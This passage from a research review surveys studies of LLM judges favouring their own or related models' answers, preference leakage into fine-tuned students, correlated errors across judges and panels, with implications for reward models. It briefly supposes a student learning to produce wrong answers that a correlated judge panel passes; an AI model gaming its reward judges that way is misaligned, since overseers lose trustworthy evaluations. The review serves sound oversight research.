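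Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with generosity and quality together. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people scored every answer as well. The researchers then fitted

judge's score = judge's offset + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference

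The offset accounts for how generous a judge is overall, and the slope accounts for whether it spreads its scores more or less widely than people do. The third term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the last applies only to answers from other models in its family. The full model also has a term for the quality being scored.

GPT and Claude judges gave extra points to text from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 for self-preference on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and 0.02 was about the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers acknowledge that if judges and people value some other feature differently, such as length, that difference can appear as favouritism in the statistical model. Neither controlling for length nor replacing the human scores with scores from judges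 outside the family changed the results much.

Llama judges also look relatively neutral elsewhere. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on HealthBench, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. Llama's lift of 3.4 points was also the smallest in the audit by Awuni and colleagues. These results don't establish that each family has a fixed level of bias that a developer can look up.

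The Qwen results are evidence against this. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges of the same versions and sizes as Awuni and colleagues did, but to compare pieces of writing advice. They also compared different judges on the same family's output. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and the Llama judge by 2.6, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. The same Qwen judge therefore favours its own family on general chat questions but is harsher on it when judging feedback about stories.

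Stahl and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of that difference may be noise. Their largest figures are for low scores given to another family's feedback, rather than high scores given to the judge's own. The Gemma judge rated Llama's feedback 5.1 points lower than the other judges did, and the Llama judge rated Gemma's 4.2 points lower. A developer who picks a judge from another family to avoid a bonus of 3 or 4 points could end up with a penalty of 4 or 5.

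Self-preference changes sign in the same way. GPT-4o overrated its own answers in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study. But on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than other judges did, while glm-4-flash rated itself 90% higher. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) points out that Claude Haiku 4.5's self-preference in the rubric study was strong on programming answers and reversed on medical ones. In that paper's own tests, which covered several subjects, Haiku was close to neutral, possibly because the opposite biases averaged out. A near-zero average is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be neutral on a particular task.

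Model names also don't always show which models a judge will favour. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for how generously each judge scored and how well each model wrote, they found that models built on Qwen tended to favour each other, in 9 of 12 pairings, even though they came from several developers. LLaVA-1.5, an open image model, favoured two successors that reuse parts of its training pipeline. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no declared connection, also favoured each other strongly. The researchers suspect overlapping training data, which nobody outside the companies can check. One-sentence captions are very different from essays or advice, so the result is more useful as a warning against relying on model names than as an estimate of how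 large the bias will be.

Koyama and colleagues also ran every judge with and without human-written captions as references. The references did not reliably reduce self-preference, at least on this task. They lowered GPT-4o's self-preference score from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64.

### Current models with their names hidden

Most of the judges so far date from 2024 or 2025. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive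 result means that the model placed its own answer closer to first than the others did on average.

All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. Moving up one place in a list of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places is about 17 percentage points of win rate. The two GPT judges had the strongest self-preference, at 2.9 and 2.2 places, and the smaller Qwen model had the weakest, at 0.3.

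Higher capability evidently does not remove the bias, although an earlier study had suggested that it might. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's verdicts and those of three strong outside models. The gap fell from 41.7 points for a Qwen judge with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Both findings can hold if very small judges are biased because they judge poorly, and larger ones are biased for some other reason.

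The medical study also shows how much the measured bias depends on the scoring format. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them more than two places higher. It gave low scores in general, but marked its own answers down less than others. An audit of raw scores alone would have concluded that it underrated its own answers.

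Ansari and colleagues report a family figure as well. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers say that this cannot separate family preference from self-preference, because for every answer one of the two related judges is the model that wrote it. Together with the self-preference figure, though, it allows a rough estimate. Let a be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer above where the other families rank it, and b the same for its sibling. Then

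(a + b) / 2 = 1.27 and a − b/7 = 1.22

The second equation has b/7 because the self-preference figure compares the model with seven judges, one of which is its sibling. If both averages weight every judge and answer equally, the solution is a ≈ 1.39 and b ≈ 1.16. The family figure would have been about 0.6 if siblings had no preference for each other. On these numbers, a judge favours its sibling's answers almost as much as its own, so judging with another model from the same family would barely reduce this bias.

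Doctors had not finished rating the answers when the paper appeared, so the judges' ratings could be compared only with those of other models. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, since two models from the same family may agree about medicine because they share a bias or because they share correct knowledge that the other families lack.

Removing the model names is a common precaution against favouritism, but in this study it slightly increased self-preference. On a subset of 200 questions, the average self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Perhaps some judges correct for bias when they can see whose answer they are ranking. Since the favouritism persists without names, it must come from something in the text. Removing the scoring criteria made no real difference either, with self-preference at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

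### What familiarity explains

The leading explanation for family preference is still that judges favour familiar text. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so it also assigns a high probability to its own text when judging it. A model from the same family, with similar training, will assign similar probabilities.

In the audit by Awuni and colleagues, an answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher when it came from the judge's own family, but only about 12% higher after the adjustment for predictability described in the previous section. The adjustment is partial because they measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. They also used a separate text-comparison model to measure how similar the judge and candidate were in general style and meaning, but this similarity did not predict which answers won. That measure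 is too coarse to detect habits such as hedging or using lists.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a causal test. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style while keeping the content as close as possible. When the shared style was "attractive", self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for a small Llama judge and from 3.3 to 1.4 for a large one. More than half of the bias in these two judges therefore seems to depend on how the answer is written. The rest remained after the rewriting, much as part of the family effect remained after the adjustment for probability.

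The cause of the remainder is unclear. Recognition may contribute, at least when judges score their own text, as the rubric study suggested. Shared beliefs may also contribute, since rewriting an answer keeps any claims that the judge would also have made. Whether the judge's approval of those claims is a bias depends on whether they are true.

Familiarity also doesn't easily explain the negative results. The Qwen judge that was harsher on its own family's story feedback presumably found that feedback predictable, as it did its family's chat answers. Either something else outweighed familiarity on that task, or predictable text is a disadvantage when the judge is looking for specific and useful advice. Awuni and colleagues describe an experiment that would help, in which an answer's predictability varies while its quality is held fixed. Until someone runs it, we can say only that familiarity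 predicts favouritism well and probably causes some of it.

### From fixed answers to training

If a judge gives the same bonus to everything its own family writes, the bonus cancels out in GRPO, as the earlier example of the four replies showed. The bonus matters in GRPO if it varies among answers from the same model, but audits rarely report whether it does.

In the medical study, a model's self-preference as a judge was 0.54 places weaker when its answer to a doctor's question was twice its usual length. In a second task, where the models conducted consultations with a simulated patient, self-preference was 0.24 to 0.33 places stronger for longer conversations. Because the favouritism varied with length, some of it would remain after GRPO subtracts the group's average. Whether longer or shorter answers would benefit seems to depend on the task. However, each model answered each question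 only once, so these figures compare answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

A student is also related to its judge differently from the models in most of these audits, which come from one developer and have similar data and design throughout. A Llama student trained on GPT's answers shares only those examples with a GPT judge. The closest case in the audits is LLaVA-1.5, which favoured successors that had reused some of its training data but had also inherited other parts of its training.

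Finally, a student's answers change during training. After a few hundred steps they may look nothing like the ones in the audit, and the judge may have weaknesses that ordinary text never exposed. Stahl and colleagues included output from students trained with GRPO, but those students had learned from three small scoring models fitted to human ratings, so they had no chance to learn what the Gemma, Llama or Qwen judge rates highly.

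## How much of the favouritism is deserved, and whether families make different mistakes

Audits of open-ended answers leave two doubts about the advice to use a judge from another family. A judge's preference for its own answers may be deserved, and a judge from another family may misjudge the same answers. Researchers can test both possibilities on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks that come with tests.

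### When a judge is right to prefer itself

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents, from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (programming tasks). Each judge read every pair in both orders and gave its verdict without reasoning first.

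Models that did better on a task chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tests) and judged more accurately (0.71 to 0.90). To measure how much of this self-preference was deserved, the researchers looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two percentages. The deserved share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself that were correct. The harmful rate is how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

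| Judge | Deserved share, maths | Harmful rate, maths | Deserved share, MMLU | Harmful rate, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 29.5 | 61.2 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6 | 34.3 | 88.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.5 | 56.9 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97.3 | 86.2 | 84.1 | 73.5 |

When the largest Qwen model preferred its own maths answer, the preference was almost always justified. But when its answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The paper concludes that strong models mostly have good reason to prefer their own answers, but that harmful favouritism persists on the questions they get wrong.

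The deserved share is weaker evidence than it looks. If a strong model has the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs, it would have a deserved share of 95% as a judge even if it always voted for itself without reading anything. The harmful rate doesn't have this flaw, but for strong models it depends on very few cases. The 86% is an average over seven opponents, with a rate of exactly 100% against five of them, and a later reproduction of the experiment had only 20 maths questions on which to test this judge.

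Reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate. For Qwen 2.5 32B, it fell from 71% to 56% on maths and from 50% to 30% on programming. Versions of the same model trained to reason at length had lower rates still, at 35% and 5%, although they also wrote their own answers and so failed on different questions. But in *Beyond the Surface*, which used open-ended prompts, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that one such reasoning model overrated itself by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

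### Favouritism or poor judging

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may simply be unable to tell which answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, and asked the judge to vote again. The opponent's answer stayed the same. The measure of bias is then

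excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On two news-summary datasets, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 and 23 points less often than for other models' inferior ones.

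The control also explains why earlier studies disagreed about the effect of model size. *Beyond the Surface* had found that self-preference shrinks as Qwen models grow, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models defend their wrong answers more. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the answers from *Beyond the Surface*, using its three outside models to decide which answer was inferior:

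| Qwen 2.5 judge | Votes for its own inferior answer (%) | Excess over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random. A random judge picks each side in half the comparisons, which looks like heavy favouritism if one side deserves to win only a tenth of them. The larger judges chose their own inferior answers much less often, but a larger share of those choices reflected real favouritism. On MMLU, the excess also rose with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B Qwen judge to 19.3 for the 72B.

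So the average of 10.4% probably understates the problem for strong judges. The medical audit described earlier supports this. Ansari and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in two current GPT models whose answers ranked second and fourth of eight overall. One of them placed its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. Differences in answer quality don't explain that ordering, and neither model is likely to have been guessing.

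The control is imperfect because two wrong answers may not be equally bad, and because other models decided which answers were inferior for open-ended prompts. It also measures only self-preference. If some replacement answers come from models in the judge's family, subtracting the votes for them removes family preference along with the poor judging. The result therefore does not contradict the 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues found for families on open-ended prompts.

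Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test with judges that reasoned first. Reasoning did not help consistently, and Qwen judges often showed more self-preference. Reasoning may therefore help mainly by making judges more accurate.

The choice of reward judge depends heavily on whether favouritism or poor judgement is the larger problem. Switching to an equally capable judge from another family can remove favouritism, but a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will pass bad answers whoever wrote them.

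### Judges that cannot answer the question

Whether a judge could have answered a question itself predicts its accuracy very well. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked financial professionals to write 160 questions with full reference answers, which took about an hour each. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues). Six models answered all the questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers as right or wrong, with three verdicts per answer. Five of the models then acted as judges.

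The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the human verdicts when picking the correct answer from a pair. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
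| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on questions it could not answer, and a human-written reference raised it to 0.83. With a reference, the small Qwen judge scored 0.63 on the questions it could not answer, well above GPT-4o's 0.30 without one. When a judge's own answer was wrong, giving it that answer as the reference made its judgments slightly worse.

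Whether the reference is correct matters much more than who wrote it. On the questions that GPT-4o got right, average agreement across the five judges, grading answers one at a time, was 0.69 when the judges were given human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

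The reference answer also affected self-preference. Judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other wrong answers, and the gap was largest when they had no reference or had written it themselves. A human-written reference reduced both the errors and the gap. Providing one is an alternative to choosing a judge from another family, at least where a correct reference exists.

The manager's question about missed deadlines has no such reference, and agreement on finance questions is weak evidence about judging tact. But advice often contains claims that are true or false. If a reply misstates the legally required notice period, a judge from any family will miss the mistake unless it has learned the law or the prompt includes it.

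### Whether other families make different mistakes

An outside judge would still be useful if it knew things that the student and its data generator did not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models differ in this respect. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

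κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option of a multiple-choice question, add up the products, and average over the questions. For chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With k options per question,

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

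If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on questions with ten options, their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9 ≈ 0.38. If their observed agreement is 0.60, κ is about 0.36. κ is 0 for models with unrelated errors and rises as they make more of the same mistakes with the same confidence.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without reference answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The largest Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice versions (41% against 51%). Every judge tended to pass more answers from models similar to itself, with a correlation between 0.35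 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. The correlation tended to be weaker for the largest judges.

Much of this favouritism could come from shared errors rather than a preference for a style, since judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The link between similarity and lenient marking is a correlation and may not be causal, but it suggests that developers should check how similar two models' mistakes are, as well as who made the models.

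The same paper has some evidence that a model learns more from another model's labels when the two make different mistakes. Across 12 pairings of a strong student with a weaker supervisor, on 15 classification tasks, the correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. These experiments used labels rather than rewards, and the supervisors were weaker than the students, but the result gives some support to using an outside judge.

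Unfortunately, strong models from different developers are becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 open models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate groups shared more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. In an earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. They all chose the same wrong answer on one ten-option question, and 36 of them did so on six others.

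*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has the most useful figures for comparing families. Nine judges from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 when they came from different families and about 0.44 when they came from the same one. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

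Only two of the 36 pairs shared a family, so the small difference is an imprecise estimate. The difference was larger, at 0.11, when the same judges chose between two answers on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments. Judges from the same family seem to share more mistakes, but most of the overlap also exists between families. A judge coming from another developer is therefore fairly weak evidence that it will catch a particular mistake.

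### Panels of judges

If no single family is safe, one natural response is to combine several. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues argued for this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) and, according to Kohli, showed that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. The idea goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as voters join, if each voter is right more often than not and they err independently.

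Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers, and a wrong answer passes if at least two accept it. If they err independently, the share that passes is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Now suppose that on 39% of the wrong answers all three give the same verdict, accepting three in ten of those, and that they err independently on the rest. Each judge still accepts 30% overall, but the correlation between any two is now 0.39, about what Kohli measured. The share that passes becomes

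0.39 × 0.3 + 0.61 × 0.216 ≈ 0.249

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts a wrong answer | 30% | 30% |
| At least two of three accept it | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| All three accept it | 2.7% | 13.3% |

Correlation removes about two fifths of the benefit of voting. It does more damage to a rule that requires all three judges to agree, which now passes about five times as many wrong answers. The exact figures depend on how the correlation arises. If some wrong answers are more convincing than others, the majority could pass nearly 28% of wrong answers. In the version above, all judges accept the same 11.7% of wrong answers (0.39 × 0.3), so adding more judges could never bring the share below that. If a panel supplies rewards, a student could learn to produce such answers.

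Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of judges,

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number on the panel. Three judges correlated at 0.39 are worth about 1.7, and Kohli's nine were worth 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93, and having the judges reason first lowered it too, to 1.94.

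The panel of nine was barely better than its best member on the main dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on the other three, by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a developer needs labelled examples to find the best member, and without them might pick a poor judge. That is probably why Kohli and the earlier paper reach different conclusions. A panel does beat its average member, which is a reasonable goal.

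Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.67 independent ones. A bigger limitation is that all of Kohli's tasks have a few fixed options. Judges could disagree more about essays because there are more ways to be wrong, or less if they all like the same polished prose.

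A mixed panel is better suited to favouritism that only one judge has. If three judges' scores are averaged, a bonus that one gives its own family shrinks to a third, but a preference they all share remains in full. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of how a model behaves tended to match the model's own description of itself, whereas human ratings of the same samples did not. Neither length nor formatting explained the difference. This shared preference would have been hard to detect without the human ratings, because agreement among judges from several families would have looked like confirmation.

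## Fine-tuning experiments: what students inherit from the data generator

Outsiders rarely know what training data two released models share, which limits what an audit can show about family preference. Fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because the researchers train the students themselves. They know which model wrote each student's examples and can check whether a judge related to that model overrates the student.

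Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose paper on preference leakage appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their definition involves a data generator G, a student trained on G's answers, a judge J that is related to G, and a judge J′ that is unrelated to G but equally good at assessing quality. Preference leakage occurs when

average score that J gives the student's answers > average score that J′ gives the same answers

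The definition covers three cases: G and J are the same model, one inherits from the other (by starting as a copy of it or training on its output), or both belong to the same family.

### Measuring leakage with two judges

In practice, nobody can identify a judge that is certainly unbiased and exactly as capable as judge J, so Li and colleagues compared two judges, each related to a different student.

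The experiments used 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered all of them. Training a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion separately on each set of answers produced six students. Both models started from versions without instruction tuning, because that tuning might already have exposed them to another model's text. The three generators then judged students built on the same base model against each other, using the 500 questions of ArenaHard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of open-ended prompts.

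Call the two students A and B, and let a and b be the judges that wrote their training data. W(A, b) is the win rate that judge b gives student A. The preference leakage score is

½ × [ (W(A, a) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, b) − M(B)) / M(B) ]

where M(A) is the average of the two judges' win rates for A, and M(B) is the same for B. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons according to its own generator and 45% according to the other judge. The average is 52.5%, and A's own generator exceeds it by 7.5 points, or 14.3% of the average. B then wins 55% according to its own generator and 40% according to the other judge, an excess of 7.5 points over 47.5%, or 15.8%. The score is the mean of the two percentages, about 15%.

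If there are no ties, the formula reduces to

score = d / (4m(1 − m))

where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and m is that student's average win rate. For evenly matched students the score is simply the gap, which is 15 points in the example. For mismatched students, the same gap produces a higher score. If A won only 20% of comparisons on average, a 15-point gap would give a score of 23%.

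The score measures how far two judges disagree, but it can't show which of them is right. A score of 15% could mean that A deserves to win 45% of the time, so judge b is fair and judge a adds 15 points for its own student. It could also mean that A deserves to win 60% of the time, so judge a is fair and judge b is biased.

### Which judges showed it

The table gives scores averaged over the two sets of questions, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers added later.

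| The two generators, which also judge | Mistral students (%) | Qwen students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, but as judges they produced almost identical win rates for GPT-trained students against Llama-trained ones. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with Llama to get an independent assessment of those students would have got nearly the same result. Switching from GPT-4o to Gemini would have changed the ranking of the GPT-trained and Gemini-trained students, but perhaps only by replacing one bias with another.

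The scores are also inconsistent with each judge having a fixed amount of favouritism. With Mistral students, pairing Llama with Gemini gives a score 16.5 points higher than pairing it with GPT-4o. With Claude in Llama's place, the difference is only 1.4 points. How much two judges disagree seems to depend on how much their preferences differ, which is hard to predict from company names.

Human labels give some indication of which judge is right. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and Li and colleagues concluded that Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 points, so the order of GPT-4o and Llama is uncertain.

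### How close the relation has to be

To save money, the researchers ran most of their further tests only on Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. That pair had the highest score among the Mistral students, so the figures below are probably higher than they would be for a typical pair.

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3 |
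| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral student that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a second Mistral student, and the original teacher judged the second student. The teacher favoured it almost as much as it had favoured the first. If a developer generates data with an open model that learned from GPT-4o, a GPT-4o judge is therefore nearly as biased as if GPT-4o had written the data.

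In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The score was 8.9%, well under half the score when the same model generated the data and judged the students. In the medical audit, by contrast, judges appeared to favour a related model's answers almost as much as their own. The difference may be because the related model wrote those answers itself, whereas here a Mistral student only imitated it.

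With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, from older series, as judges, the score was only 2.8%. This is poor evidence that an older model from the generator's family is a safe choice, because rewording the judge's instructions can change a score by more than that. Rewording raised the score for GPT-4o and Llama on ArenaHard from −1.5% to 4.5%, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. The older judges were also weaker. A judge that often chooses at random pulls every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gap between judges whether or not they are biased.

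Together, these tests strongly support the rule that the generator should not also be the judge, and less strongly support the rule that the judge should come from another model family.

### What the student picks up

As noted earlier, judges did no better than guessing at recognising their own students' answers. But a small text classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of three generators had produced a student's training data, so the students' text does contain traces of the generator. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports a related test, in which a small Llama judge tried to tell a Qwen teacher's answers from a Qwen student's. On pairs where the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, its accuracy fell from 65.8% before the student trained on the teacher's answers to 58.1% afterwards.

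The rewriting test shows which traces matter because Li and colleagues used a Qwen model to remove one kind of feature at a time.

| Feature removed | GPT and Gemini (%) | Llama and Gemini (%) | GPT and Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Format | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Wording | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

Style and format (tone, sentence rhythm, layout) matter more than word choice. Since the researchers removed each feature separately, we don't know how much would remain if they removed all three together. The rewriting may also have given every answer some of Qwen's traits, which would make any two students look more alike.

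Diluting the generator's text also reduces leakage. The researchers replaced part of the 30,000 examples with human-written answers or answers from several other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the original generator. Leakage rose with the generator's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students tended to show more leakage, although the trend was uneven. Another 12 Llama and Qwen students, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 23% and 36%.

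Dilution might not help in the same way in reinforcement learning, because GRPO responds only to a bonus that varies among the student's answers. A student trained on a mixture could show less leakage on average but vary more from answer to answer, which would give a related judge more variation to reward. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Learning from a model's choices instead of its text

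One experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to using a judge as a source of rewards. They first trained Mistral on human-written answers. GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the student learned from those choices through DPO. When the same models judged the students, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained to imitate the models' text. When an untrained student saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%.

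A model's choices therefore seem to pass on much less of its taste than its writing does. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a judge for training, but the experiment didn't test the situation the usual advice is about, in which a student first imitates a generator and is then rewarded by a related judge. In Li and colleagues' work, students either copied a model's text or learned from its choices, never both. The judge also made all its choices before training began, unlike in reinforcement learning.

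### Correcting the bias with human labels

A second measure, error bias, uses human verdicts and so avoids the question of which judge to trust. It is

share of pairs the target should lose but the judge says it wins − share of pairs the target should win but the judge says it loses

If a judge wrongly favours the target in 30% of the pairs the target should lose, and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the pairs it should win, the error bias is 18 points. A judge that makes many mistakes still has an error bias of zero if these two rates are equal.

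Li and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-4, using human-labelled pairs that included answers from models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

| Method | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all pairs | 20.7 |
| A correction that depends on the kind of pair | 7.3 |

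The method that worked estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar examples and adjusts its verdicts to compensate. Telling the judge to be impartial did not help, and applying the same correction everywhere made the results worse, presumably because the bias varies. A developer could use the successful method to correct rewards, but would need new calibration examples as the student's answers changed.

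These figures may not measure preference leakage. The main text describes pairs with one answer by a GPT-trained student, but the appendix adds that GPT-4 wrote the other. If so, the 17.8 points reflect GPT-4 preferring its own answers to its student's, which is ordinary self-preference. The leaderboard comparison is also inconclusive. GPT-4's AlpacaEval verdicts placed three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than human votes did, but in a list of about 40 models, a shift that small could easily be chance.

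### A test with newer models

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in current models and did not find it consistently. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students. The researchers set aside 200 for testing and trained two 8-billion-parameter models, a Granite and a Qwen, on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the trained models' outputs on seven measures, such as correctness and safety.

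If the Claude judge favoured students trained on Claude-written data, its scores for both students should have risen relative to the GPT judge's as the amount of that data increased. None of the seven measures showed a statistically clear rise for both. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, the gap by which the Claude judge's scores exceeded the GPT judge's grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite student.

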